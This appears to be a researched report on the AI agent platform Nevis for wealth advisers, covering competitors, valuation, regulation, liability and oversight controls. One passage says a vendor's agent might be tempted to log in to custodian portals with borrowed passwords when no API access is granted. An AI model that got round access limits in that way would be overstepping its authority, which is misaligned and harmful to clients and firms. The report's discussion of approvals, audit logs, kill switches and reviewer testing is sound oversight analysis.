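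Refusal or delay would be a bigger risk than the fee. Orion's *Integration Interview*, a questionnaire for companies that want to connect, asks about customer demand, which data the two systems should exchange and whether the applicant would share revenue. Orion can therefore examine a vendor's business before deciding whether to grant access. Orion also owns Redtail, so if Nevis wants to become the place where firms keep their client records, as ICONIQ suggests, it will be asking Orion for the data it needs to replace Redtail.

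### Missouri's ban on using clients' passwords

If a platform refuses access or charges too much, a vendor might be tempted to log in with the client's password. Advisers have done this mainly for 401(k)s, the retirement accounts many Americans have through their employers. Suppose Peter Lowe has $400,000 in a 401(k) at Fidelity. His adviser needs to know how he has invested it because it is a large part of the couple's savings, but the account is outside the systems the adviser uses for their other money.

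Peter enters his Fidelity username and password into Pontera's software and gives the adviser permission to manage the account. The adviser chooses the trades in Pontera, which then logs in to Fidelity as Peter to carry them out. Fidelity now effectively blocks this arrangement. InvestmentNews' *Missouri finalizes rule barring advisors from using Pontera and other credential-sharing tools* (2026) estimates Pontera's charge at 0.3% of the assets, which would be $1,200 a year for Peter's account.

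Missouri has gone further and made the practice grounds for disciplining the adviser. The amendment in the Missouri Secretary of State's *Dishonest or Unethical Business Practices by Investment Advisers and Investment Adviser Representatives* (2026) bans "using the client's own unique identifying information such as username and password" to access the client's account. The state published its final order on 15 October. Under the timetable in the Missouri Secretary of State's *Missouri Register* (2026), the ban should have taken effect on 30 November.

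Missouri's securities division gave four reasons for the rule: account security, possible breaches of the client's agreement with the account provider, custody of funds and recordkeeping. Breaching the agreement with the provider might void Peter's protection against fraud. The brokerage Stifel objected that the rule created uncertainty about access that clients had authorised. Pontera asked for an exemption where the client consents, the software encrypts the password and the adviser never keeps it. The state adopted the rule unchanged.

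Henry-Moreland and Kitces see some merit in the ban but think it misses the cause of the problem. Advisers use clients' passwords because many 401(k) providers won't offer an API. Some have outdated technology, and others want to make it harder for the money to leave. Alex Barned of Absolute Capital, which competes with Pontera, defends the providers. He told Cohen that the obstacle is often the employer's plan documents, which may bar outside advisers. He also said that Missouri still allows access if the client, adviser and provider all agree.

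The rule probably has little direct effect on Nevis. There is no evidence that Nevis uses clients' passwords. InvestmentNews says the problem is confined to state-registered advisers, whereas firms as large as Nevis's customers normally register with the SEC, which hasn't taken a position. But the rule also names individual representatives, and states license many who work for SEC-registered firms, so the boundary may be less clear.

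The rule's wording also doesn't cover an agent that logs in to a custodian's portal with the adviser's own password. A vendor without an API connection might be tempted to fall back on this, but the custodian could still forbid or block it. States disagree about whether advisers may use clients' passwords. Washington has warned advisers that using Pontera could be unethical, while Texas and Rhode Island allow this kind of access under certain conditions.

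For accounts like Peter's, the adviser may have to go back to asking for a PDF statement. Nevis's software could probably read the balance and add it to the couple's record, but the figure would be out of date within days, and Peter would have to make any trades himself.

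## Will firms pay for a separate platform when so many rivals offer the same?

A few large firms already pay for Nevis, and more probably will. It is much less certain that they will pay enough to justify a $500 million valuation. Many rivals are adding similar features to software that advisers already use, and in September 2026 Anthropic, whose models Nevis has built on, announced its own product for advisers.

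### Where the rivals started

Most of Nevis's competitors began by doing one job and kept adding others. Around the time Focus announced that it had chosen Nevis, DeepVest added financial planning to its AI agents and Docupace rebuilt its operations software around a single client record, according to *Fintech bytes* (Almazora, 2026).

AI notetakers had the most urgent reason to expand. dwealth.news' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 3/17/26)* (2026) reports that the 2026 T3 software survey listed 14 of them, up from one the year before. InvestmentNews' *Zeplyn pivots towards ‘Agentic AI’* (2026) puts the number at more than 15 and describes the market as too small to support them all.

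Jump raised $80 million in its own Series B, $10 million more than Nevis. Its chief executive, Parker Ence, said the money would fund "an AI-native operating system". Another start-up, Avantos, announced funding the same week and describes its product in the same words, according to InvestmentNews' *‘AI-native operating systems’ get buy-in from mega-RIAs*. Jump's customers include Focus and Merit Financial Advisors, which has been buying other advisory firms. Jump is also testing a way to open accounts for clients of Schwab and Fidelity, Cohen reports.

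Hazel began as a notetaker too, but it belongs to Altruist, a custodian. Altruist added tax planning to it in February 2026, and shares in Schwab, LPL and Raymond James tumbled amid wider fears about AI, according to InvestmentNews' *LPL, Orion add Anthropic's new AI for advisors*. Altruist added a financial planning agent in September (dwealth.news, *AI & Finance™*, 2026), and Vanguard has since acquired the company (*Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*, September issue). Altruist could afford to charge very little for Hazel if the tool attracted custody business, whereas Nevis has to make its money from software.

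InvestmentNews' *Fintech bytes* (2026) reports that Zocks, another notetaker, introduced an MCP connection in April 2026 that lets advisers use its client data inside Claude or ChatGPT. An adviser might then rarely open Zocks but would still have a reason to pay for it.

Among the CRMs, Slant has added workflows, forms for gathering client data and AI agents. Wealthbox introduced agents in spring 2026 that can search a firm's client records and act on them. In the April issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*, Henry-Moreland and Kitces wrote that Wealthbox had taken so long to add them that it might struggle to catch up with newer companies.

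The older platforms already include several of the programs that Nevis has to connect. InvestmentNews reports that Orion's Denali AI draws on the company's own CRM, portfolio management and planning software. Advisor360° sells its Wealth OS in modules, so a firm can buy onboarding or reporting and keep its other software.

Tandems and Zeplyn sell products that look more like Nevis's. Tandems, formerly SigFig, claims that its assistant Hamilton can handle up to 80% of an adviser's daily tasks, which deserves as much scepticism as Nevis's 80% figure. Almazora reports that more than 5,000 advisers use Tandems, at companies such as Wells Fargo and New York Life, and that it has $80 billion in assets across 2.7 million accounts. That is about $30,000 per account, compared with roughly $1.7 million per client at United Capital, a typical Nevis customer. Tandems and Nevis may therefore not compete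 for many of the same contracts yet.

Zeplyn started with notetaking and now sells Zeplyn Workflows, which turns a firm's written procedures into processes that run across different programs. It has more than 50 specialised agents and connects to more than 30 systems. Each workflow has a named owner and a history, which should make a stalled account application easier to find.

An advisory firm can also build its own software. Savvy Wealth, which does this for its own advisers, raised $100 million in September 2026. AI has made programming much cheaper, so more firms could do the same, and Nevis's very large customers can best afford it.

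| Kind of rival | Examples | Advantage over Nevis | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notetakers that expanded | Jump, Zocks, Hazel | Many advisers already use them every day | Most of their experience is with meetings |
| CRMs with AI | Slant, Wealthbox | They already hold the client record | A firm with another CRM would have to switch |
| Older platforms | Denali AI, Wealth OS | They control much of the data themselves | They have less reason to work well with competitors' programs |
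| Other layers over existing tools | Hamilton, Zeplyn Workflows | Hamilton has large banks as customers; Zeplyn has published more about its approval steps | They need the same permissions from custodians and software companies |
| In-house software | Savvy Wealth | It can fit one firm's way of working exactly | One firm bears the whole cost |

Advisers rarely change software, which helps the established companies. Only about 3% to 5% say they intend to switch, according to InvestmentNews' *Incumbents strike back against standalone AI tools*. Even if 5% switched every year, fewer than a quarter would have switched after five years. A firm may therefore choose a slow AI feature in the CRM it already owns over a better one elsewhere.

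A firm can add Nevis without giving up its CRM, so reluctance to switch is less of an obstacle for Nevis than for a new CRM like Slant. Nevis also has a real problem to solve, since advisers are much less satisfied with how their programs connect than with the programs themselves, according to Kitces Research findings in InvestmentNews' *Advisor360 embeds financial planning from Conquest Planning*.

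### Claude for Financial Advisors

Anthropic's product is an add-on to the ordinary Claude chat program. It has eight "skills", which are ready-made instructions for recurring jobs, and 11 connectors to other companies' software. One skill checks marketing material against SEC rules, and another compares a client's portfolio with its target allocation.

Suppose the Lowes come back for their first annual review. The adviser types "/pre-meeting" and their names. Claude's agents fetch the portfolio's performance from Tamarac, the latest retirement projection from MoneyGuidePro and the last meeting's notes from Zocks, then write an agenda. The adviser would otherwise open all three programs and copy the results into a Word document. This also fairly describes what Nevis sells. The example closely follows one in InvestmentNews' *Anthropic debuts Claude For Advisors* (2026).

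The connectors cover some parts of an adviser's work much better than others:

| Type of software | Connected in the first version | Missing from the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio management and reporting | Addepar, Black Diamond, Orion, Tamarac | – |
| CRM | Wealthbox | Salesforce |
| Financial planning | MoneyGuidePro | eMoney, RightCapital |
| Estate planning | Wealth.com | – |
| Meeting notes | Zocks | Jump, Hazel |
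| Investment products | BlackRock, iCapital, Vanguard | – |
| Custodian | None | Schwab (announced), Fidelity |

The empty custodian row matters most. Cohen describes Schwab as the first custodian to integrate the product, which would make it available to more than 16,000 advisory firms, but the connection was not yet live in early November. Once live, it will only let Claude read data. An adviser could use it to find out that the Lowes' joint account is still waiting for Peter's signature, but not to open an account for them. Nevis's best defence is therefore to have its agents make changes at the custodian, such as opening accounts, provided that custodians let them.

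Most software for advisers has a flat fee per user. Anthropic's business plans instead include a usage allowance and charge extra for each token, or small chunk of text, beyond it. A firm that runs agents all day could therefore get a large bill. InvestmentNews points out that flat-fee vendors pay for tokens themselves, so their light users subsidise the heavy ones.

This subsidy could be fragile. Suppose a vendor has ten users, eight of whom use $20 of tokens a month and two of whom use $400. The total cost is $960, so a flat fee of $120 per user brings in $1,200 and leaves $240 after costs. If the eight light users move to a plan that charges for usage, the vendor has $240 in revenue and $800 in costs. It then has to charge the other two more than $400 each or limit what they can do.

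Nevis has some protection because it sells to whole firms, so light users can't cancel individually. But if it charges a flat fee, its costs will rise as its agents do more work, while its revenue won't. Anthropic earns money whether advisers use Claude directly or Nevis's agents call it, so it has little reason to cut Nevis off, though it could make it harder for Nevis to compete by keeping its own product cheap.

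In February, Anthropic's Peter Nolan described the company's role in wealth management as "providing the building blocks, while the experts build on top". Ready-made workflows for advisers go further than that. Nevis could switch to another company's models, and Tandems already sends each task to whichever of several models suits it best. Switching would make Nevis less dependent on Anthropic as a supplier, but Anthropic would still be a competitor.

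Milemarker collects a firm's data in one store. In the November issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*, Henry-Moreland and Kitces wonder how much firms need such a store when off-the-shelf AI tools can connect to each program directly. The same doubt could apply to Nevis's shared client record. Some evidence supports Nevis's approach. The cheap model in BizAgentBench did far better when it started with all the customer's information, though stronger models may benefit less.

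### What Focus bought

Focus chose Nevis as its "enterprise AI platform" even though it already had Jump and Claude. The rollout starts with account opening for an undisclosed number of advisers, and Ferri expects the software to take on more administration over time.

Swan and Ferri describe the plan differently. Swan wrote that Focus advisers would use Nevis as "a single AI operating system". When Cohen asked how Nevis would fit with Jump and Claude, Ferri said, "There is no change to the tools our teams use today." Focus gives its staff a set of approved tools and will decide later how they fit together.

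The contract supports the idea of a hub, because Focus had already given a notetaker to hundreds of advisers and still saw a need for something that connects its custodians, CRM and planning software. Focus also began with a task that needs several systems at once. A group with 330 locations probably can't move every office to the same programs quickly, so connecting the existing ones may be more practical than replacing them.

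But Focus has not yet chosen a single hub. Nevis takes meeting notes, which is Jump's main job, and Jump is testing account opening at Schwab and Fidelity, the two custodians that Focus Partners Wealth uses. Within a year Focus could have two products that do both jobs. It could then compare them and bargain over price, which would be worse for Nevis. Whether Focus renews its contract with Nevis, and which other tools it drops, will be much better evidence of whether firms will pay for a separate platform than the original signing was.

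### Too many hubs

Henry-Moreland and Kitces, who also works for Focus, accept in their November InvestmentNews column that Nevis may be building something useful, but they doubt that enough firms will buy it.

They argue that every software company wants to make the program an adviser keeps open all day, because it seems more valuable than one that supplies data in the background. So CRMs add dashboards, portfolio systems add workflows and custodians add both. The adviser ends up with several programs that can produce the same report and has to work out which one to use. A dedicated hub is meant to fix this, but it is another program to buy and log in to.

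They also argue that the industry hasn't settled on one all-in-one program because too many companies are trying to build one, and that AI makes each company's features quicker to copy. Jump and Hazel already have far more users than newer hubs, so Nevis may find it hard to grow enough to reward its investors.

A firm that connects every pair of its eight programs needs 8 × 7/2 = 28 connections. With one hub, it needs only eight. With three hubs, each connected to all eight programs, it needs 24, which removes most of the benefit. No real firm connects every pair, so even one hub saves less than this suggests. A firm that buys Nevis and keeps two other would-be hubs could easily end up with more connections than before.

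Small firms have the least reason to pay for a separate platform. The owner of an eight-person office can learn a few programs well and may be happy with the AI that comes with the CRM. But a large group that has bought dozens of firms may have offices with different CRMs and planning tools. Orion's Denali AI might work well for an Orion customer, but a group where only some offices use Orion needs something that works for the rest. Nevis seems to understand this, judging by its customer list.

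Brochado makes the investors' case mainly by describing advisers' daily work. She told Grigera Naón that Nevis has built "a platform that does all these things" in place of several outdated systems. If she is right, customers could eventually cancel some of their other software and spend that money on Nevis, but Focus hasn't cancelled any yet.

Investors can also accept most of Henry-Moreland and Kitces' argument, expect most AI hubs to fail, and still buy the shares. Suppose Nevis has a one-in-four chance of becoming worth $2.5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value would be $625 million, more than the $500 million valuation, though years of waiting and further share issues would reduce the return. A customer would gain less than an investor if Nevis succeeded, and would have to move its workflows elsewhere if Nevis closed.

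### The closure of Wove

That happened to users of Wove, a platform from the custodian BNY Pershing. At its launch, BNY Mellon (2023) promised that advisers could go from planning to account management "without having to re-enter data" and have time to serve more clients. Nevis now makes much the same promise. BNY decided to dismantle Wove in autumn 2026, after a little over three years, because too few advisers had adopted it.

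Wove combined portfolio management, financial planning and a CRM. BNY supplied a program for each, but firms could connect their own instead. InvestmentNews' *Pershing winds down Wove after failing to gain adoption* (2026), also by Henry-Moreland and Kitces, suggests that Wove tried to do too much at once. Advisory firms work in very different ways, so each extra component could disappoint some of them.

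Altruist did better by starting small. It offered rebalancing, performance reporting and billing free to firms that used it as custodian, which could save them $10,000 or more on portfolio software. It added other products gradually.

Some of Wove's problems were specific to custodians. Wove could work with several custodians, but BNY clearly hoped it would bring more assets to its own custody business. Nevis has no such business. Big financial institutions also struggle to build software, because projects compete for money and often depend on decades-old systems. Fidelity once wanted its Wealthscape platform to replace outside portfolio tools but reversed course in 2024. Schwab's Portfolio Connect dates from 2018 and still offers little beyond basic reporting and billing. Schwab may find it easier to get good software to its advisers by investing in Nevis than by building its own.

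Wove also launched before AI agents could do much office work. Advisers may have found that a better interface wasn't worth the trouble of switching platforms, but software that completes an account application could be. Wove's closure is therefore only moderate evidence against Nevis.

The lesson about breadth applies better here. Swan's list of uses runs from meeting notes to financial plans, and nearly every firm already has a program for the larger jobs. In Kitces Research's 2024 survey, 95% of advisers had planning software, 92% had a CRM and 87% had performance reporting. Focus seems wise to begin with account opening, which looks more like Altruist's approach than Wove's.

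Wove's fate should also affect how firms buy Nevis. A firm can leave Nevis fairly easily if it keeps its existing CRM as the system of record. Making Nevis the system of record instead, as ICONIQ suggests, would save the cost of the CRM but leave the firm with much more to rebuild if Nevis fails or a new owner changes its plans.

### How much revenue would justify $500 million?

A company's revenue multiple, its valuation divided by its annual revenue, usually falls as growth slows. At a multiple of ten, Nevis would need $50 million in annual revenue to justify its reported valuation, or $2.5 million from each of 20 customers.

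The table shows what other multiples would require. It assumes that Nevis's customers have $700 billion in client assets, charge an average fee of 0.5% because their clients are rich, and have as many employees per dollar of assets as Focus. Together, they would then have about $3.5 billion in revenue and 7,700 employees.

| Multiple of revenue | Revenue Nevis needs | Average per customer | Share of customers' revenue | Cost per employee per month |
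|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100M | $5M | 2.9% | $1,080 |
| 10 | $50M | $2.5M | 1.4% | $540 |
| 20 | $25M | $1.25M | 0.7% | $270 |
| 50 | $10M | $500,000 | 0.3% | $110 |

The 1.4% figure doesn't look outrageous. If Henry-Moreland and Kitces are right that tools like Nevis could cut a firm's overhead by about 5% of revenue, customers would pay Nevis a little over a quarter of what they save. But $540 per employee is a lot compared with general AI tools. InvestmentNews' *Which AI platform should RIAs actually be using?* (2026) puts the full cost of Microsoft's Copilot for business at about $42.50 per user per month. Nevis would have to show that it does much more than a general assistant.

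The average per customer is misleading because Focus is much bigger than the others. If each firm paid in proportion to its assets, and the $700 billion included all of Focus's assets, Focus would have to pay about $41 million of the $50 million. Copilot for Focus's 6,300 people would cost $3.2 million a year. A customer that large can expect a discount, particularly while it has other tools that do some of the same work.

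If Focus negotiates its bill down to $10 million, the other 19 customers would have to pay an average of $2.1 million each. That might be possible for United Capital, which would have about $120 million in revenue at a 0.5% fee. But if Nevis counts $500 billion of Focus's assets, about 16 of the others average only $2.8 billion in client assets and $14 million in revenue. A $2.1 million bill would be 15% of that revenue, three times what the software might save them. At ten times revenue, a $500 million valuation is hard to justify with the present customers unless Focus pays a great deal. At 20 times revenue it is much easier to justify, but investors will pay that multiple only if they expect Nevis to keep growing quickly.

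They also need the company's value to rise far above $500 million. At ten times revenue, a $2.5 billion valuation would require $250 million in annual revenue. If Nevis kept charging 1.4% of its customers' revenue, and those customers kept charging fees of 0.5% of client assets, they would need to manage $3.5 trillion, as much as six firms the size of Focus.

Alternatively, Nevis could sell to ordinary advisory firms. One with $4.2 million in revenue would pay about $60,000 a year at the same rate, so Nevis would need some 3,300 of them, or about a fifth of the 16,544 firms that the Investment Adviser Association counted, to add $200 million to its first $50 million. Nevis would have to win them from the CRMs and notetakers they already use, and Swan couldn't travel to meet each one.

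## Who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake?

The advisory firm is responsible to its clients and to the SEC for most mistakes, whichever company wrote the software. The firm may be able to recover some losses from the vendor, but only as far as their contract allows. The law is fairly clear about the firm's duties but much less clear about who bears the final cost, especially after a fraud.

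### The duties a firm keeps

An adviser has to act in its clients' interest. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. A client can agree to a narrower service, such as advice on one account, but can't waive the duties altogether. The duty of care includes a reasonable understanding of what the client wants, so a firm that relies on an agent's notes needs some reason to trust them.

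The Act also lets the SEC punish a firm that fails to reasonably supervise its people. An AI agent isn't a person, so this provision applies to the employees who run the agent or approve its work. A separate compliance rule covers most of what this provision misses, by requiring written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations and a review of them at least once a year. A firm with no procedure for checking an agent's work might be breaking this rule, though one wrong figure doesn't prove a violation.

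The SEC has no special rule for advisers that outsource work, but their general duties still apply. The agency proposed such a rule in 2022, with detailed requirements for choosing and monitoring vendors, and withdrew it in June 2025.

Firms must keep certain records for at least five years, including written communications about their investment advice and about moving clients' money. These clearly include a recap email that recommends an investment, but it is less clear whether they include the raw transcript behind it. In *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026), compliance lawyer Leila Shaver warns that notetakers "quietly create business records". No general SEC rule requires a human to review everything an adviser creates with AI, although Shaver says the SEC requires this. Reviewing the output is still often the easiest way to meet existing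 duties.

In 2024 the SEC amended Regulation S-P, its rule on client data, adding requirements for incident response and vendor oversight. Alston & Bird's *SEC Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025) describes these requirements as a focus for examiners. Large firms had to comply by December 2025 and smaller ones by June 2026. If a criminal gets into client records held by a vendor such as Nevis, the vendor has to tell the advisory firm within 72 hours of discovering the breach. The firm then generally has 30 days from learning of it to notify the affected clients, unless it investigates and finds that serious harm is unlikely. The firm can have the vendor send the notices but remains responsible for them.

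Employees can also leak data without a breach. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) points out that free versions of ChatGPT and Claude generally use what people type to train the models, unless the user changes the settings. An approved platform with a business contract may therefore be safer than banning AI if staff ignore the ban.

### The vendor's contract

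The amended Regulation S-P doesn't require a written contract with the vendor, but a firm would struggle to meet the 72-hour deadline without one. The contract also determines what the firm can recover if the software causes a loss. Nevis's contracts with customers such as Focus are private. Contracts for business software commonly limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees, sometimes with a higher limit for data breaches, and seldom promise that the output will be accurate.

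Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year for its platform and an agent's mistake costs a client $400,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year of fees, the firm could recover at most $60,000 from the vendor and would have to cover the other $340,000 with its own money or insurance. A customer as large as Focus can probably negotiate better terms than an eight-person office.

Nevis could have duties of its own if it counted as an investment adviser. The Advisers Act defines an adviser, broadly, as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. Nevis presents itself as a software supplier, and taking notes or filling in account forms almost certainly doesn't meet that definition. Building financial plans comes closer. If an agent recommended particular investments for the Lowes and their adviser merely passed the recommendation on, a court or the SEC might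 treat Nevis as an adviser even though it calls itself a software supplier.

Regulators have left much of this question open. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its views on brokerage and advice from AI agents, including "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. They were mainly concerned about trading by retail customers, but the SEC's answer could also affect vendors like Nevis.

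### Three mistakes

The Lowes' paperwork could go wrong in ways that lead to quite different legal results:

| Mistake | Who should notice | Who corrects it | Settled | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure in a meeting summary | The adviser, or Siobhan if she gets a recap | The firm | The firm can't escape its duty of care by blaming the software | Whether Siobhan's failure to object reduces what the firm owes her |
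| Wrong beneficiary on an account form | Support staff, the adviser, the client who signs | The client, on a new form | The custodian generally pays whoever the form names | Whether the person left out can make the firm pay |
| Transfer on a faked instruction | The firm, then the custodian | Both, by trying to recall the money | A firm with power to send clients' money to others generally needs a programme for detecting identity theft | How the firm, custodian and client share the loss |

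In the first case, the summary records the money for Siobhan's roof as $15,000 instead of $50,000, and the adviser invests the other $35,000. The mistake costs her $3,500 if the investments fall by 10% before the roofer's bill arrives, but if they rise by that much, she gains $3,500 and has no loss to claim for. The firm should correct the summary with a dated note and keep the original, since overwriting it would hide what the adviser relied on.

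Siobhan couldn't sue for the $3,500 under the Advisers Act. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and get their fees back, but not to claim damages. She would have to bring a state-law claim, such as negligence or breach of contract, and many advisory contracts require arbitration for such disputes. A sensible firm would pay her. The firm would probably get nothing from the vendor, which could reply that the adviser was supposed to check the summary.

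The beneficiary mistake is easy to fix while the client is alive but very hard to fix afterward. Suppose Siobhan also opens a retirement account. She first tells the adviser to leave it to her brother, then changes her mind and chooses her sister, but the agent enters the brother. Siobhan signs without noticing. She can correct the mistake with a new form at any time before her death. After that, the form she signed generally overrides her will, and the custodian will pay her brother.

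Her sister could ask a court to correct the form, which usually takes strong evidence of what Siobhan wanted. She could also sue the firm, but she was never its client, and states differ on when a non-client can sue a professional for negligence. The firm would point to Siobhan's signature. The sister's best evidence would be the transcript in which Siobhan changed her mind. But Siobhan might live another thirty years, and a firm that deletes its records after five would no longer have the transcript. Firms that use notetakers have a good reason to keep any record about beneficiaries for as long as the account exists.

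In the third case, a criminal clones Peter's voice, phones the firm and asks it to send $200,000 to a new account for a house purchase. The software transcribes the call accurately and an agent prepares the transfer. An employee compares the form with the transcript, finds that they match and approves the transfer. Every check on the agent's accuracy passes, because the agent did what the caller asked.

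Calling Peter back on the number in the CRM would be a better check, but it can also fail. The criminal might have emailed the firm a week earlier with a "new phone number", which another agent then added to Peter's record. The firm could block transfers for several days after any change to contact details, and require Peter to confirm a new payee through the custodian's app. InvestmentNews' *SEC will prioritize AI scams and spoofing in 2027 examinations* (2026) warns that confirming a wire by voice may no longer be enough. It notes that advisory firms have more authority to move a client's money than anyone except the client, but tend to have weaker defences than custodians.

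Once the money has left, the firm and custodian have to act before the criminal moves it again. The least settled question is who pays for what they can't recover. State laws on wire transfers divide such losses between banks and their customers, largely according to whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had both agreed on. But in this case the instruction came through an adviser with real authority over the account, and a broker isn't always a bank under those laws. The contracts between the client, firm and custodian would matter a great deal, as would the firm's failure to call Peter. Using an AI agent might change little, except that the client's lawyer would ask why software could change a phone number without anyone verifying it.

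The SEC can penalise a firm for poor controls whether or not the client gets the money back. *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) reports that on the day the SEC published those priorities, it reached a settlement, with a $175,000 penalty, with an adviser that had failed to implement its identity theft programme.

### What SEC examiners will look for

The SEC's examiners visit firms, ask for documents and can refer problems to its enforcement staff. They publish a list of priorities each year. According to the disclaimer in the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025), the list has no legal force and creates no new obligations.

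The summary that the SEC (2026) published with the 2027 list in October includes "Operational resiliency, cybersecurity, and protection of customer information" and "super intelligence and other advanced technologies" that may affect compliance, fraud prevention and investor protection. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Hunter explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term, so it doesn't indicate how capable an adviser's software is.

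The SEC's full list of exam priorities, quoted in Warrant's *SEC 2027 exam priorities* (2026), mentions firms that use generative tools for "research, drafting, coding, and client communications". Examiners are assessing whether these firms still comply with "existing, technology-neutral obligations". The same rules therefore apply to a recap email whether an employee or an agent wrote it. The previous year's list dealt with office work more directly. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, it covered policies for supervising AI in back-office operations and fraud detection, as well as advisers' use of third parties to access clients' accounts.

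Examiners are putting new emphasis on deepfakes. Hunter reports that they will test whether firms are ready for AI-written phishing messages and faked voices and video. The 2026 list focused more on whether firms described their own use of AI truthfully, which examiners will still check.

Focus may get particular attention because the SEC's 2027 exam priorities single out firms that have grown through acquisitions or have widely scattered branches (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). With 330 locations, Focus would need to show that every office using Nevis follows the same approval rules or has a good reason not to.

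In a July 2026 survey, 85% of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points in a year, according to *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026). Yet *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight or on vendors' cybersecurity. The SEC has reportedly been asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI, but as of November it had announced no penalties over employees' AI use.

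### Approvals, logs and limits

Vendors can reduce these risks with ordinary controls. Zeplyn's include pauses for approval, a history of each workflow and fixed rules for validating data. Those rules would catch an impossible birth date, but they wouldn't catch an agent wrongly listing Siobhan's brother as a beneficiary, because he is a valid one.

An audit log is most useful if it records where each entry came from, who approved it and what that person could see at the time. For the beneficiary form, it should link the brother's name to the sentence in the transcript that the agent relied on. An employee could then read the rest of the conversation and find the mention of the sister.

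Limits on what an agent can do, like those Schwab sets for outside agents, are a stronger safeguard than instructions in its prompt. A firm also needs a way to turn an agent off, for instance by cancelling its access keys to other systems. That stops new actions, but someone still has to find those already in progress, such as a faulty form waiting for a client's signature.

Public accounts of Nevis give less detail about approvals than Zeplyn's do. Advisers can review recap emails before sending them, but it is unclear whether an agent can submit an account application or change a phone number without approval, so a firm should get an answer in writing.

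Randall describes a white paper from DeepVest, another AI vendor, that suggests other questions, such as whether client data trains the model, whether an independent auditor has tested the vendor's security and whether the firm can export the full audit trail. The questions are sensible, though DeepVest has its own product to sell. Its advice that meeting transcription needs only moderate supervision is less convincing when an agent will act on the transcript.

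### Do people read what they approve?

All of this depends heavily on people checking what they approve, and they may well not. An employee who has approved 200 correct applications will probably read the next one less carefully.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured something similar in a medical experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, they asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

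Comparing a name with a passport is easier than reading a scan, so advisers' staff may do better than the radiologists did. But the radiologists knew they were in a study and saw a wrong suggestion nearly a third of the time, and someone who sees one error a month may be less alert.

If 18% of applications contain an error, as in the earlier 20-step example, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors would miss mistakes in 1.8% of all applications, while one who catches 46% would miss them in nearly 10%.

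Requiring more approvals could make this worse, since each one gets less attention. It seems better to require fewer and have the reviewer do some independent work. For a beneficiary form, the software could hide the agent's answer, have the reviewer enter the name from the client's instructions, andflag any difference.

A firm can also measure how well its staff catch mistakes. Airport security systems sometimes add a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. An advisory firm could similarly plant mistakes in its approval queue and block the faulty forms from reaching a client or custodian. If staff caught 60 out of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, and the firm shouldn't yet rely on their approval to protect clients.
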